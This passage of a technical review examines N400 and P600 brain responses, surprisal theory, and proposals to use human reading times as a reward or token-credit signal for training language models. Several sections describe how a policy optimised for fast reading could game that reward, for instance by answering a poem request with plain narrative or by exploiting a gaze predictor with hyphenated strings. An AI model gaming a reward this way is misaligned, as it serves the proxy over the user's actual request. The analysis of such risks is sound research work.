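The fourth account comes with a working neural network, the Sentence Gestalt model. The network reads a sentence word by word and keeps a running representation of the event it describes in a layer of 100 units. In training it has to answer questions about the event, such as who did what to whom, often before the sentence has got that far. The layer therefore comes to carry expectations about the event as well as facts. The model's equivalent of the N400 is the total change a word makes to this layer, where $a_i(w_n)$ is the activation of unit $i$ after the $n$th word:

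$$\text{N400}_n=\sum_{i=1}^{100}\big|a_i(w_n)-a_i(w_{n-1})\big|$$

The prediction for the second opening depends on how much "left" has changed the represented event. If the restaurant still makes a meal likely, "menu" changes little. The network behaves this way with a similar anomaly, "For breakfast the eggs would only eat". People show only a slightly larger N400 at "eat" in this sentence than when boys are eating. The network also shows only a small change there, and it still treats the eggs as the food.

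| Account | N400 after "left the restaurant" | N400 after "entered the apartment" | Where integration effort appears |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction | larger | larger | outside the N400 |
| Retrieval | about the same | larger | P600 |
| Integration | larger | larger | N400 |
| Update of meaning | about the same, if a meal still seems likely | larger | N400 at first, possibly P600 for resolving conflicts |
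| Observed | about the same | larger | |

All comparisons are with "entered the restaurant". The observed pattern favours the retrieval account and is compatible with the update account. But it came from only 26 participants, and failing to find a difference in a group that small doesn't show that there is none.

The P600 results also only partly match the theory. "Menu" produced a larger P600 after "left the restaurant", as predicted, but after "entered the apartment" it did so only at electrodes over the back of the head. Delogu and colleagues attribute this to overlap, since a strong, long-lasting N400 can cancel a positive shift that follows it. To correct for the overlap, researchers fitted the voltages with a regression model containing plausibility and association. When they held association constant, the expected P600 appeared. But the two odd versions are about equally implausible,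 so a model in which only plausibility can vary is bound to give them similar voltages. The correction therefore shows that overlap could explain the missing P600, but doesn't establish that it does.

### The case for surprisal

The largest relevant data set comes from nine laboratories that recorded the brain responses of 334 people as they read sentences such as "The day was breezy so the boy went outside to fly a kite", in which a noun (here "kite") was either expected or not. At four-millisecond intervals after the noun appeared, researchers estimated the separate effects of its cloze probability, its rated plausibility and its similarity in meaning to the rest of the sentence.

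Predictability had a strong effect, which began about 200 milliseconds after the noun appeared and peaked at around 330. Plausibility had a smaller effect, from about 350 to 650 milliseconds. Similarity had no reliable effect. The researchers concluded that the N400 reflects a cascade in which retrieval dominates as the wave rises and integration contributes as it falls. *Understanding words in context*, an EEG study of children, cites several experiments that compared the two processes, and prediction had a much larger effect in the N400 window in all of them.

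Michaelov and colleagues suspect that even the small plausibility effect is really an effect of predictability. Cloze probability measures predictability poorly for unlikely words. If 35 people complete a sentence and nobody writes a particular word, its cloze probability is zero, whether its real chance is one in a thousand or one in a million. Plausibility ratings could then seem to matter only because they distinguish unlikely words from extremely unlikely ones. A language model's surprisal can capture that difference directly.

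To test this, Michaelov and colleagues recorded the brain responses of 50 people as they read 125 sentence openings, each with four possible endings. For the opening "On his vacation, he got some much needed", the best ending was "rest", a related one was "relaxation", an unrelated but sensible one was "sun", and an implausible one was "airlines". On average, 49.8 per cent of people had supplied the best ending. The related and unrelated endings both averaged 2.3 per cent and were equally plausible. The researchers took surprisal from the largest version of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, and measured each N400 as the average voltage between 300 and 500 milliseconds after the ending appeared.

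Michaelov and colleagues compared predictors by how much each one improved a regression model of single responses that already included word frequency. The chi-squared statistic for the improvement was 126.6 for surprisal, 114.5 for plausibility ratings, 49.1 for the better of two measures of similarity to the context, and 31.6 for cloze probability. Once surprisal was in the model, the statistic was only 1.9 for adding plausibility and 0.4 for adding similarity, neither reliably different from zero. They conclude that prediction alone can explain effects that others had attributed to plausibility or similarity.

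This is the best evidence for surprisal as a summary of the N400, but it doesn't settle what the brain is doing. GPT-3's surprisals correlated at 0.85 with the plausibility ratings, so the two are hard to tell apart statistically. GPT-3 may predict the N400 well partly because its probabilities already reflect much of what people mean by plausible. Averaging over 200 milliseconds also hides differences in timing, which were the main sign of a separate plausibility effect in the data from 334 people. Michaelov and colleagues leave open whether their result would hold moment by moment.

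### Surprising words and surprising meanings

Surprisal also doesn't fully explain the brain response to "relaxation" and the other related endings in the same experiment. That response was almost the same as the response to the best endings, although people supplied the best endings about twenty times as often. GPT-3's surprisal was lower for the related endings than for the unrelated ones, but not by enough to match the brain response. Adding each ending's similarity to the best one improved the match slightly, but the improvement was no longer significant after correction for the number of tests.

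The update account offers a natural explanation. In surprisal theory, the size of a reader's belief revision equals a word's surprisal because the interpretations include the exact words of the sentence. Suppose instead that the reader's beliefs concern only the event, $E$. The revision is then smaller:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(E\mid w_{\le t})\,\|\,P(E\mid w_{<t})\big)=s(w_t)-\sum_E P(E\mid w_{\le t})\big[-\log_2 p(w_t\mid E,\,w_{<t})\big]$$

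The sum at the end is the surprisal a word would still have if the reader already knew what had happened but not how the writer would phrase it. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 1/2 chance that the man on vacation got some rest. If he did, the writer will use "rest" with probability 15/16 and "relaxation" with probability 1/16, and neither word fits any other event. "Rest" then has a surprisal of 1.1 bits and "relaxation" 5 bits, but either word raises the event's probability from 1/2 to 1, a revision of 1 bit. If the N400 reflects this revision, it should be the same for both words.

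Word order provides a sharper contrast. Any competent language model would give a low probability to the misplaced "neatly" in "the ironed neatly linen". People respond to it with a P600 but no increase in the N400. The Sentence Gestalt model also shows no larger change when words arrive in the wrong order, because the event being described stays the same. The model reproduces 16 known N400 effects in all. However, it learned from events in a small artificial world, so researchers can't run it on the sentences people read and compare its fit with GPT-3's.

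Penalizing a language model for its own surprisal during training discourages unusual phrasing as well as unusual claims. To the extent that the N400 follows changes in meaning, a penalty based on it would mainly discourage unusual claims, so it would add information that token probabilities don't directly provide.

### When association hides implausibility

Associations between words also affect the N400, which complicates that picture. The nonsense string "When the moon is rusted, it is available to buy many stars" produces a smaller N400 at "stars" than a similar string without "moon", even though there is no sensible event for the reader to update.

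In normal reading, association between words often affects the N400 less than whether the sentence makes sense. Coulson and colleagues showed people related pairs such as "tin" and "aluminum" and found a much smaller N400 to the second word than in unrelated pairs. When they put the same pairs into sentences, such as one in which someone "put a tin can right down the garbage aluminum", the earlier "tin" still reduced the N400 to the last word, but only a little. Whether the sentence made sense had a far larger effect.

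Aurnhammer, Delogu and colleagues (2023), in *The P600 as a continuous index of integration effort*, tested much stronger association. Their German participants read a paragraph about a tourist whose suitcase is too heavy for his flight, which mentions both the tourist and the suitcase several times. In the next sentence, the woman at the check-in desk dismisses, weighs or signs the tourist, depending on the version. The critical word, "tourist", is the same in all three versions, so its length and frequency can't explain any difference between them.

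| | Dismissed the tourist | Weighed the tourist | Signed the tourist |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People who supply the critical word | 80% | 9% | 2% |
| Plausibility, from 1 to 7 | 5.8 | 3.7 | 1.4 |

The figures are averages over 60 such stories. In a self-paced reading test with 42 participants, people spent longer on the sentence the less plausible it was. In a separate EEG experiment, the P600 also grew as plausibility fell, but the N400 did not differ between the three versions. Based on the cloze probabilities, "tourist" has roughly five bits more surprisal after "signed" than after "dismissed", so if the N400 depended only on surprisal, it should have differed clearly between those two versions.

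The experiment also tests rival theories that explain missing N400 effects by a second, loose reading of the sentence. In "The hearty meal was devouring", for example, a reader who ignores the grammar can take the meal to be what was devoured. According to these theories, such a reading keeps the N400 small, and its conflict with the grammar produces the P600. "Weighed the tourist" is easy to repair in this way, because the woman could have weighed the suitcase. "Signed the tourist" has no such repair, so the theories predict a larger N400 and no P600, but Aurnhammer and colleagues found the opposite.

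Repetition probably accounts for much of the missing N400. In an earlier Dutch experiment with similar stories, a woman talked to a suitcase, and the N400 effect was absent after a paragraph about the suitcase but returned when the odd sentence opened the story. So the N400 can respond to implausibility, but a writer can mask it by mentioning the relevant word a few times first. Answers from a language model repeat their key terms constantly. (Association can also outweigh a "not", which bears on whether the N400 registers falsehood.)

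### Surprisal in two instalments

Krieger and colleagues asked whether surprisal from language models could reproduce these patterns. They used the restaurant and tourist experiments and a third one with 40 participants. Its sentences described somebody sharpening or eating an axe after stacking wood or watching a film. In this third experiment, association and expectation each reduced the N400, while only expectation affected the P600. The researchers computed surprisal with three German models of 176 million, 876 million and 13 billion parameters, and used it to re-estimate the voltage at each moment.

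No model matched either component in all three experiments. The two larger ones did fairly well on the axes. The largest model gave "menu" a higher surprisal after "left the restaurant", so it predicted an N400 difference that people hadn't shown. The smallest model barely distinguished the two restaurant openings, which matched the N400, but apparently because it was worse at predicting what someone leaving a restaurant would do next. No model captured the P600 for "menu" or reproduced the step from "weighed" to "signed".

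Some of these failures may be due to weak models, since much stronger ones now exist. But a better model can't solve the underlying problem, because a word's surprisal is a single number and can't match both the N400 and the P600. In the restaurant sentences, the surprisal of "menu" would have to be the same whether John enters or leaves to match the N400, but higher when he leaves to match the P600.

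Krieger and colleagues conclude, unusually, that the P600 is a better index of surprisal than the N400, provided that surprisal reflects everything readers know about language and the world. They argue that the N400 has looked like a surprisal signal partly because expected words in ordinary text are usually also associated with the preceding words, and partly because association also influences language models' predictions. They expect better models to fit the P600 more closely, but their evidence for this is mixed. The largest model fit the P600 best overall in two of the experiments, and the smallest did in the third.

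The same results could also mean that the N400 is a response to surprisal, but under quick expectations based on the association between restaurants and menus. Cloze probability measures what people expect when they have unlimited time to think, while a reader 300 milliseconds into a word may not yet have made full use of the fact that John was leaving.

Li and Futrell make this idea precise by splitting surprisal into two parts that add up to the whole. Shallow surprisal is how unexpected a word is under a quick, approximate reading of the context, and they link it to the N400. Deep surprisal comes from the discrepancy between that reading and a fuller one, and they link it to the P600. In the example, most of the surprisal of "menu" would be deep after "left the restaurant", while much of it would be shallow after "entered the apartment". The split might also explain why garden-path words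 take far longer to reread than ordinary words with the same surprisal, since a bit of deep surprisal could take longer to process than a bit of shallow surprisal.

### How far "surprisal plus integration difficulty" holds

"Surprisal plus integration difficulty" is a reasonable first approximation of what the N400 and P600 measure together. It also fits self-paced reading times, which rose with implausibility in the tourist experiment even though the N400 did not. But it describes the N400 alone poorly. The N400 is closer to a measure of how unexpected a word's meaning is, and it is much smaller for words that the context has already brought to mind. Any contribution from integration effort is small and late.

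The phrase also assumes that the two parts are separate, and the theories disagree about this. In Retrieval–Integration theory, they are different processes, and the P600 reflects integration. The cascade account places at least some of integration on the falling side of the N400. In Li and Futrell's account, the difficulty behind the P600 is part of surprisal, so adding it to a word's full surprisal would count it twice. The retrieval account currently fits the controlled experiments best, mainly because of the tourist and restaurant results, but those results come from groups of about 30 people and from sentences designed to separate association from plausibility.

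Because association with the context makes the N400 smaller, a reward that penalised large N400s could miss implausible words. After a paragraph about a tourist, it would penalise the implausible "signed the tourist" no more than "dismissed the tourist", even with perfectly clean recordings. Penalising large P600s would distinguish the two phrases, but it would also penalise "neatly" in "the ironed neatly linen", where only the word order is wrong.

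## What would a model learn if faster reading were the reward?

When a signal is used as the reward, what the policy learns depends on what raises or lowers that signal. Researchers know what mainly makes reading times longer or shorter, and they know it well enough to calculate which policy would earn the most reward.

### The best policy

Suppose a reader spends a fixed time $a$ on each token, plus $b$ for each unit of human surprisal, plus $c$ for each letter. A reward for faster reading is the negative of that time:

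$$r_t=-\big(a+b\,s_H(y_t)+c\,\ell(y_t)\big),\qquad s_H(y_t)=-\ln p_H(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

Here $p_H$ stands for the reader's expectations and $\ell$ for the number of letters. The natural logarithm keeps the algebra short and makes one unit of surprisal equal to 1.44 bits. Rare words also take longer to read, but a term for rarity would work like the term for length.

Training looks for the policy with the highest average reward after subtracting the KL penalty. A short proof in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) finds that policy with ordinary calculus. Let $R(y)$ be the total reward of an answer $y$, and let $\lambda$ be a multiplier that makes the probabilities add up to 1. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to the probability of every answer is zero:

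$$R(y)-\beta\Big(\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}+1\Big)+\lambda=0$$

So $\ln\pi(y)$ equals $\ln\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)+R(y)/\beta$ plus a constant that is the same for all answers. The negative surprisals of the tokens add up to the logarithm of the probability that the reader gives to the whole answer. For an answer with $T$ tokens and $L$ letters, the best policy is therefore

$$\pi^*(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}\;=\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\;p_H(y)^{\,b/\beta}\;e^{-(aT+cL)/\beta}$$

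In words, it is the starting model's probability, times the reader's probability raised to the power $b/\beta$, times a penalty on length.

If the reader and the model have the same expectations, the two probabilities combine into $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{1+b/\beta}$. Leaving length aside, the reward then only sharpens the model's distribution, making probable answers more probable and improbable ones less probable. The table shows this for a choice between three one-token answers. It also shows the effect of rewarding slower reading, which changes the exponent to $1-b/\beta$.

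| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Faster reading rewarded, $b/\beta=1$ | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Slower reading rewarded, $b/\beta=1/2$ | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Slower reading rewarded, $b/\beta=1$ | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Slower reading rewarded, $b/\beta=2$ | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.67 |

A reward for slower reading first weakens the model's preferences, then erases them and finally reverses them. Equal probabilities produce gibberish when the vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, though they look harmless with only three options. The length term also changes sign, so every extra word earns more reward, and without a cap on length there may be no best policy.

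For a single token, developers can get the second row of the table without any training by lowering the temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the model's probabilities as it writes, from 1 to 1/2. For longer answers, training on the reward and lowering the temperature give different results. The best choice at each step also depends on the rewards still to come, as *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows for rewards given step by step. Suppose a model begins with "I" 60 per cent of the time and then picks evenly among ten verbs, and otherwise begins with "Thank", which it always follows with "you". Each answer with "I" has a probability of 0.06, and "Thank you" has 0.4. Training on the reward squares these probabilities and rescales them, which raises "Thank you" from 40 to 82 per cent. A temperature of 1/2 would lower it to 31 per cent,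 because "I" is the more probable first word. So as well as favouring likely words, the reward steers the policy towards openings that leave little doubt about what comes next, as stock phrases do.

If the reader and the model disagree, the reward pulls the policy towards what the reader expected. Suppose the model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.9 and "Sydney" 0.1 as the capital of Australia, while the reader gives them 0.3 and 0.7. The best policy still writes "Canberra" 79 per cent of the time at $b/\beta=1$, but only 41 per cent at $b/\beta=3$. The KL penalty protects the right answer here only because the starting model gave it a high probability.

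*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that, with this penalty and a finite set of options, the best policy gives some probability to every option that the starting model allows. But that probability can be too small to matter. As $\beta$ shrinks, nearly all the probability moves to the answer with the shortest total reading time, which is an empty answer.

### Steering a model by predicted reading time

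Säuberli and colleagues didn't train a policy, but their method comes close to a direct test of this formula. They call the factor on predicted reading time the gaze weight. When this weight equals $-1/\beta$, a text's log-probability plus its weighted reading time equals its log-probability under the best policy, up to a constant. A more negative weight therefore corresponds to a weaker KL penalty. A trained policy would draw texts at random from this distribution, whereas Säuberli and colleagues look for the highest-scoring text using beam search, which keeps the eight best partial texts at every step.

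The language model was a version of Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, and the gaze predictor was a fine-tuned GPT-2. The researchers generated short stories from six prompts with gaze weights between −5 and +5. They recorded 12 native and 12 non-native speakers of English reading the stories generated with weights of −2, 0 and +2. Each person read six stories, two for each weight, and rated each one for difficulty, naturalness and interest on four-point scales.

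| Average first-pass reading time per word | Native readers | Non-native readers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No guidance | 90 ms | 130 ms |
| Change at gaze weight +2 | +30 ms | +48 ms |
| Change at gaze weight −2 | −11 ms | −13 ms |
| Change at +2, word length and prevalence held constant | 0 ms | +8 ms |
| Change at −2, word length and prevalence held constant | −1 ms | 0 ms |

The method works, and it slows readers down more easily than it speeds them up. The researchers point out that a text can always get harder, but there is a limit to how easy it can get.

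The last two rows show how the effect works. Once the regression model included word length and prevalence (the share of native speakers who know a word), no measurable effect remained for native readers, with intervals from about −4 to +4 milliseconds. For non-native readers, an effect of 8 milliseconds remained at +2. The prevalence figures come from native speakers, so they may understate how many words in those stories the non-native readers didn't know.

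The prompt about a person who always finishes second shows the same thing. Without guidance, the story opens with a character who had "always been the bridesmaid, never the bride". With guidance at −5, she had "always been the girl who came in second". The idiom is highly predictable once it has begun, but "bridesmaid" is a long and fairly rare word, and the guidance replaced the idiom with short, plain words.

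This is because an extra letter adds far more reading time than an extra bit of surprisal. In these data, each extra letter added 21 milliseconds to a native reader's first-pass time. Wilcox and colleagues found 2 to 4 milliseconds for each bit of surprisal, so one letter adds about as much time as five to ten bits. Suppose a developer sets $\beta$ so that $b/\beta=1$, as in the second row of the table of probabilities. At 3 milliseconds per bit, each extra letter then divides a word's relative probability by about 130. The resulting preference for short words would overwhelm the sharpening from 0.60 to 0.78. A larger $\beta$, chosen so that each letter cuts the relative probability by only 40 per cent, would leave almost no sharpening, from 0.60 to 0.62. The comparison is rough, because the two numbers come from different experiments and the 21 milliseconds include some of the effect of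 frequency and surprisal. But even at a third of that figure, an extra letter would add more time than two bits of surprisal.

The language model's own score for the stories supports the same conclusion, although it is weaker evidence than it looks. Average log-probability was highest at gaze weight 0 and fell in both directions. Some fall is almost inevitable, since unguided beam search already looks for the most probable text and any other goal pulls it towards less probable text. But if predicted reading time had been a multiple of the model's surprisal, a negative weight would have left the ranking of texts unchanged, and the score would not have fallen at −2. The predictor was evidently rewarding something other than high probability under the model.

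At negative weights, the stories tended to have more words and longer sentences, although the formula predicted that they would shrink towards nothing. A likely reason is that the researchers trained the predictor on standardised times, where an average word scores zero. With a negative weight, every word that people read faster than average then adds to the total reward instead of reducing it slightly, so the model loses its incentive to stop. Using raw milliseconds would restore that incentive.

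The repetition that set in beyond ±3 differed by direction. The sample at −5 repeats several clauses beginning "the one who". At +5, the model joined about twenty words with hyphens into one, which is an easy way to get a long predicted reading time. On the stories that people did read, the predictor's estimates correlated with the measured times almost as well (0.55 for native readers and 0.59 for non-native readers) as they did on data held back from training (0.60). Nobody read the stories at ±5, so we don't know whether readers would have slowed down as much as predicted at the hyphenated word or just skipped it.

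Both groups found the stories harder as the gaze weight rose. Non-native readers also rated the stories generated at a weight of +2 as less natural, while ratings of interest barely changed. Säuberli and colleagues conclude that guidance made little difference to quality. That seems fair for moderate weights and light fiction, but 24 people rating 18 stories are too few to detect a small loss in quality. Because the stories are invented, they also can't show whether guidance leads to factual errors, the failure that matters most in an assistant.

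### Fitting readers instead of speeding them up

In *Reverse-Engineering the Reader*, Kiegeland and colleagues reward a model for predicting reading times, not for shortening them. They try to move the policy's probabilities towards $p_H$. A reward for fast reading instead multiplies those probabilities by a power of $p_H$, so it keeps changing them even after they match $p_H$.

They fine-tuned the small, medium and large versions of GPT-2 on three collections of eye-movement data. At each step, they refitted a regression model that predicts first-pass reading time from surprisal, word frequency and word length, and used the negative of its average squared error as the reward. Across models and collections, fine-tuning increased surprisal's contribution to predicting reading times by 2 to 81 per cent.

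The models also got worse at predicting text, as measured by perplexity. They did slightly worse on a test of whether a model gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a nearly identical ungrammatical one. When they continued news articles, they usually repeated themselves more. For the large GPT-2, for example, the share of distinct words fell from 85 to 69 per cent after training on the Provo collection, or to 77 per cent with a strong KL penalty.

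This matches the earlier finding that the best predictors of text are not the best predictors of readers. It also adds causal evidence, because the researchers changed the models' fit to readers and the models' quality changed. The repetition is harder to interpret, because some of the damage may come from thousands of training steps on very little text rather than from imitating readers. Provo, the smallest collection, had only about 1,100 tokens for training and led to the most repetition in most comparisons. All of this evidence comes from GPT-2, a 2019 model, and from passages that people wrote. The researchers had no reading times for the models' own output.

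### Is predictable text good text?

If a developer corrected for word length and rarity so that the reward depended on surprisal alone, the formula would give the sharpened model. Whether that is an improvement depends on how quality varies with probability.

The best-known warning comes from Holtzman and colleagues, who found in 2019 that the most probable continuations of an open-ended text degenerate into extreme repetition. *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (2020) sampled responses across a wide range of probabilities and had crowdworkers rate each one on a five-point scale. Ratings rose with probability over most of the range and dropped at the very top, a pattern the paper calls the likelihood trap. *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* (2022) proposes that ratings peak when a text's surprisal is close to the average for text sampled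 from the model, as it was for highly rated text in the paper's data.

That puts the peak close to where an ordinary, well-calibrated model already writes when it samples at random. Mild sharpening can still help by removing the very improbable tokens the model occasionally draws, but further sharpening eventually hurts. The curve also falls at the improbable end, which is evidence against rewarding slow reading. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) cites earlier work in which raising the temperature made stories only slightly more novel but clearly less coherent.

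Newer models are less prone to loops. Bolliger, Haller and colleagues rejected GPT-2 for an eye-tracking experiment because its most probable texts repeated themselves, but three newer models with 2.7 to 13 billion parameters gave usable texts with the same methods. Text from beam search can still be poor when it doesn't loop. *The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026) analyses human ratings in which beam search text averaged 2.00 out of 5, the lowest of the methods tested, while text by people averaged 3.26.

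All this concerns how models write before or without training on preferences. After such training, the relationship changes. Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024), in *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*, start from the same formula for the best policy and take logarithms:

$$\ln\pi^*(y)=\ln\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)+\frac{R(y)}{\beta}+\text{constant}$$

Here $R$ is the score from a reward model trained on human preferences. The average of the left-hand side is nearly the same across large samples of answers from the trained policy, so samples with a higher average reward must have a lower average probability under the starting model. Tan and colleagues prove this and observe it in open models. The result concerns averages over the trained policy's answers and doesn't imply that an odd answer is better than a plain one. But a developer who adds a bonus for predictability to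 a preference reward should expect a lower preference score, at least to the extent that readers' expectations resemble the starting model's.

Preference training may already reward familiar text. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that annotators systematically favour such text, and they report finding this "typicality bias" in preference data sets. They see it as a main cause of mode collapse, in which a trained model keeps giving a few similar answers. If they are right, a reward for low surprisal would reinforce a bias that is already too strong. The bias would also make the reward harder to validate. Readers' speed and their choices could agree because both favour the familiar, and that agreement would not be evidence that the familiar answer was better.

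Trained models write more predictably. Nik Khah and Bahreini had two families of open models with 7 billion parameters write very short stories at each stage of training. They measured how surprising each family's stories were using an untrained model from the other family. Stories from the trained stages were 7 to 9 per cent less surprising per token for one family and 24 to 25 per cent less for the other. Most of that change came when the models learned to imitate example answers, before any training on preferences, so typicality bias in the preference pairs can't be the whole explanation. The researchers also had the model from each stage choose the better story in a pair. Training barely changed these choices. On the central estimates, the tendency to choose the more predictable story never rose by as much as a percentage point. With only ten prompts, though, a shift of about five points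 is possible for the pairs that differed most.

More predictable text isn't reliably faster to read. Cekini and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Terra rewrite 496 news articles in its own words while keeping the facts, then ran their gaze predictor on both versions. On average, surprisal fell by 6.5 per cent, but the words were less common and 6 per cent longer. Predicted reading time per word rose from 229.9 to 233.4 milliseconds. Since the rewrites were 2.7 per cent shorter, predicted time for the whole article still fell by about 1 per cent. A reward for faster reading would therefore favour the journalists' versions if it were calculated per word, but the model's if it were calculated over the whole text. Cekini and colleagues trained their predictor only on text by people, so a small, consistent error on the model's prose could account for these tiny differences.

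### Measured reading of generated text

Real readers are a better check. *EMTeC* (Bolliger, Haller and colleagues, 2024) provides eye movements from 107 native English speakers reading texts by the three newer models, and Säuberli and colleagues trained their predictor on these data. For each of 42 prompts, the EMTeC researchers generated texts in up to five ways. Greedy search always takes the most probable next token, and beam search searches for the most probable text overall. The other three methods draw tokens at random, either from the full distribution or from a shortlist of the more likely ones.

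| | Average surprisal under GPT-2 | First-pass reading time | Total reading time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy search | 3.91 | 265 ms | 323 ms |
| Beam search | 3.95 | 267 ms | 331 ms |
| Random, shortlist by total probability | 4.00 | 267 ms | 325 ms |
| Random, 50 likeliest tokens | 4.09 | 268 ms | 326 ms |
| Random, all tokens | 4.12 | 268 ms | 329 ms |

These times leave out words that nobody looked at. Greedy search and beam search, which both look for probable text, have the lowest surprisal, as expected. But people read greedy text fastest and beam text slowest in total reading time, mostly because they spent longer on the words they reread in beam text. If total reading time tracked predictability, the two times should have been close together.

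We can't conclude much from the order, because the whole range is 8 milliseconds, while times for single words have a standard deviation of about 230. Beam search wasn't available for one of the three models, so its average covers only two. Bolliger and colleagues also discarded prompts that produced unsuitable texts and avoided models that repeated themselves, which removed the degenerate texts where a large effect might have appeared. Among presentable texts, the way a model picks its tokens seems to make little difference to reading speed.

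The kind of text affects reading time far more than the decoding method does. People spent 273 milliseconds per word on fiction and 404 on poetry. Switching from a poem to a story reduces reading time per word by more than fifteen times as much as switching from beam search to greedy search. A policy rewarded for fast reading could therefore gain much more by writing the wrong kind of text than by writing the right kind well, for instance by answering a request for a poem with plain narrative. The KL penalty discourages this only to the extent that the starting model would rarely do it. Many learning algorithms use a baseline that compares reading times only between answers to the same prompt, but this doesn't remove the incentive either, because the poem and the narrative would both be answers to the same prompt.

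### When easy reading is the goal

None of this counts against the reward when a developer wants text that is easy to read, as in text simplification. Säuberli and colleagues also suggest using it to produce material for language learners, who need text simple enough to follow but hard enough to teach them something. Positive and negative gaze weights are both useful here, and a teacher can raise or lower the difficulty without retraining the language model. Because the gaze predictor is separate from the language model, developers could replace it with one trained on data from the intended readers.

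The reward still needs a check on content. The shortest and plainest text always scores best, so a simplifier trained only to reduce reading time will drop whatever is hard to say simply. A developer could ask for rewrites of a fixed source, as Cekini and colleagues did, check each one for missing or altered facts, and use reading time only to choose among those that pass. Reading times are suited to breaking ties in this way between texts with the same meaning.

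First-pass reading time is also a narrow measure of ease. Säuberli and colleagues note that simplifying a text usually involves its sentence structure and overall organisation, while their guidance mostly changed vocabulary. They tried go-past time, which includes rereading, but their predictor estimated it much less accurately. They also didn't test anyone from the groups that most need simplified text, such as people with communication impairments.

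For native readers, if word length and prevalence account for the whole effect, a developer can replace the gaze predictor with a simpler penalty on long and little-known words, based on a word list. This penalty is easier to inspect, and there are no neural network errors for a policy to exploit. A policy can still exploit the word list, but a person reading the penalty can work out how. The case for a gaze predictor is stronger for non-native readers, because word length and prevalence left some of their slowing unexplained. The predictor in this experiment had learned only from native speakers, so a natural next step is to try one trained on data from learners.

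## Can reading times show which tokens earned a score?

Even if reading times measure quality poorly, they could help a developer divide a reward model's score for an answer among its tokens, because they might show which words the reader's judgement depended on. Galliamov and colleagues built a method called GazeDistrib that uses reading times as weights in this way. It cut the number of training steps by almost half in their experiments, but those experiments can't show whether the reading times were the reason.

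### GazeDistrib

Once the policy has finished an answer of $n$ tokens, a gaze predictor estimates the total reading time $t_i$ of each one. The token's reward is

$$r_i=R\,\frac{e^{t_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}e^{t_j}}$$

where $R$ is the reward model's score for the whole answer. The fraction is a softmax, a standard way to turn a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1.

The units of $t$ determine how unequal the shares are. If $t$ were in milliseconds, a token with a time of 300 would get $e^{100}$ times the share of a token with a time of 200, so a single token would receive nearly all of the score. Galliamov and colleagues don't state their units, but their sample texts show normalised scores between 0 and 0.5. On that scale, no token can get more than $e^{0.5}$, or about 1.65, times the share of another, so GazeDistrib divides the score almost equally.

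The sentence "Napoleon died in 1815" is false because he died in 1821. The table treats each word as one token and uses the average scores that Galliamov and colleagues report for nouns, verbs, prepositions and numerals.

| | Napoleon | died | in | 1815 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average gaze score for this kind of word | 0.230 | 0.270 | 0.039 | 0.044 |
| Token reward if $R=+1$ | +0.270 | +0.282 | +0.223 | +0.225 |
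| Token reward if $R=-1$ | −0.270 | −0.282 | −0.223 | −0.225 |
| Token reward if $R=-1$ and the gaze scores were ten times larger | −0.357 | −0.534 | −0.053 | −0.056 |

Only $R$ determines whether a word's reward is positive or negative. If the reward model scores the sentence +1 despite the mistake, the wrong year gets a positive reward. If it detects the mistake and scores the sentence negatively, every word is penalised, and "died" gets the largest penalty. The gaze scores give the year slightly less than the 25 per cent of the penalty it would get from an equal division, and larger gaze scores give it much less.

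Many algorithms subtract an expected reward before updating the policy, so an update can make a token less likely even if its reward was positive, or more likely even if its reward was negative. But this correction comes from the algorithm's estimates, not from the reader.

### Shares from the reward model or from people

GazeDistrib adapts a method that needs no data from readers. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) divides the score among the answer's tokens using attention, the weights with which a transformer combines information from different tokens. The method takes the weights from the reward model's last layer, at the point where the model computes the score, and rescales them to add up to 1 over the answer. The reward model already computes these weights, so the method adds almost no computation.

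The reward model's attention has a clear advantage over gaze because its weights come from the network that produced the score. A gaze predictor has no connection with the score, and neither does the policy's own attention, which Chan and colleagues also tried. On a task of writing positive film reviews, the policy's attention did about as well as giving the whole reward at the end, while the reward model's attention did clearly better.

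Attention doesn't reliably show what influenced a score, though. In *SCAR*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give the example of a film review in which attention assigns much of the credit to the final full stop. Their method blanks out parts of the answer, rescores the rest, and rewards each part with its average effect on the score over many combinations. This average is the Shapley value, which economists use to divide the proceeds of joint work. It can be negative, as it is for most of the words in "disturbing to sit through" in the same review, even though the review as a whole scores well.

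The evidence for using negative shares is mixed. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) estimates each token's influence from the reward model's gradients, which show how the score would respond to a small change in the token. Shares based on the size of the influence worked better than shares that also used its sign. *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also keeps one sign for the whole answer and still outperforms dividing the score equally. GazeDistrib's single sign is therefore a limitation, but probably a smaller one than putting the weight on the wrong tokens.

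Hu and colleagues estimate how much the planned update at each token would raise the reward model's score, and give larger weights to tokens with higher estimates. In a bad answer, these are the tokens it helps most to suppress. In one training answer, the policy listed the Amazon's rainfall under "Tap water", and "water" got a high weight. These weights depend on whether the answer scored above or below average, whereas GazeDistrib gives the same text the same weights in both cases.

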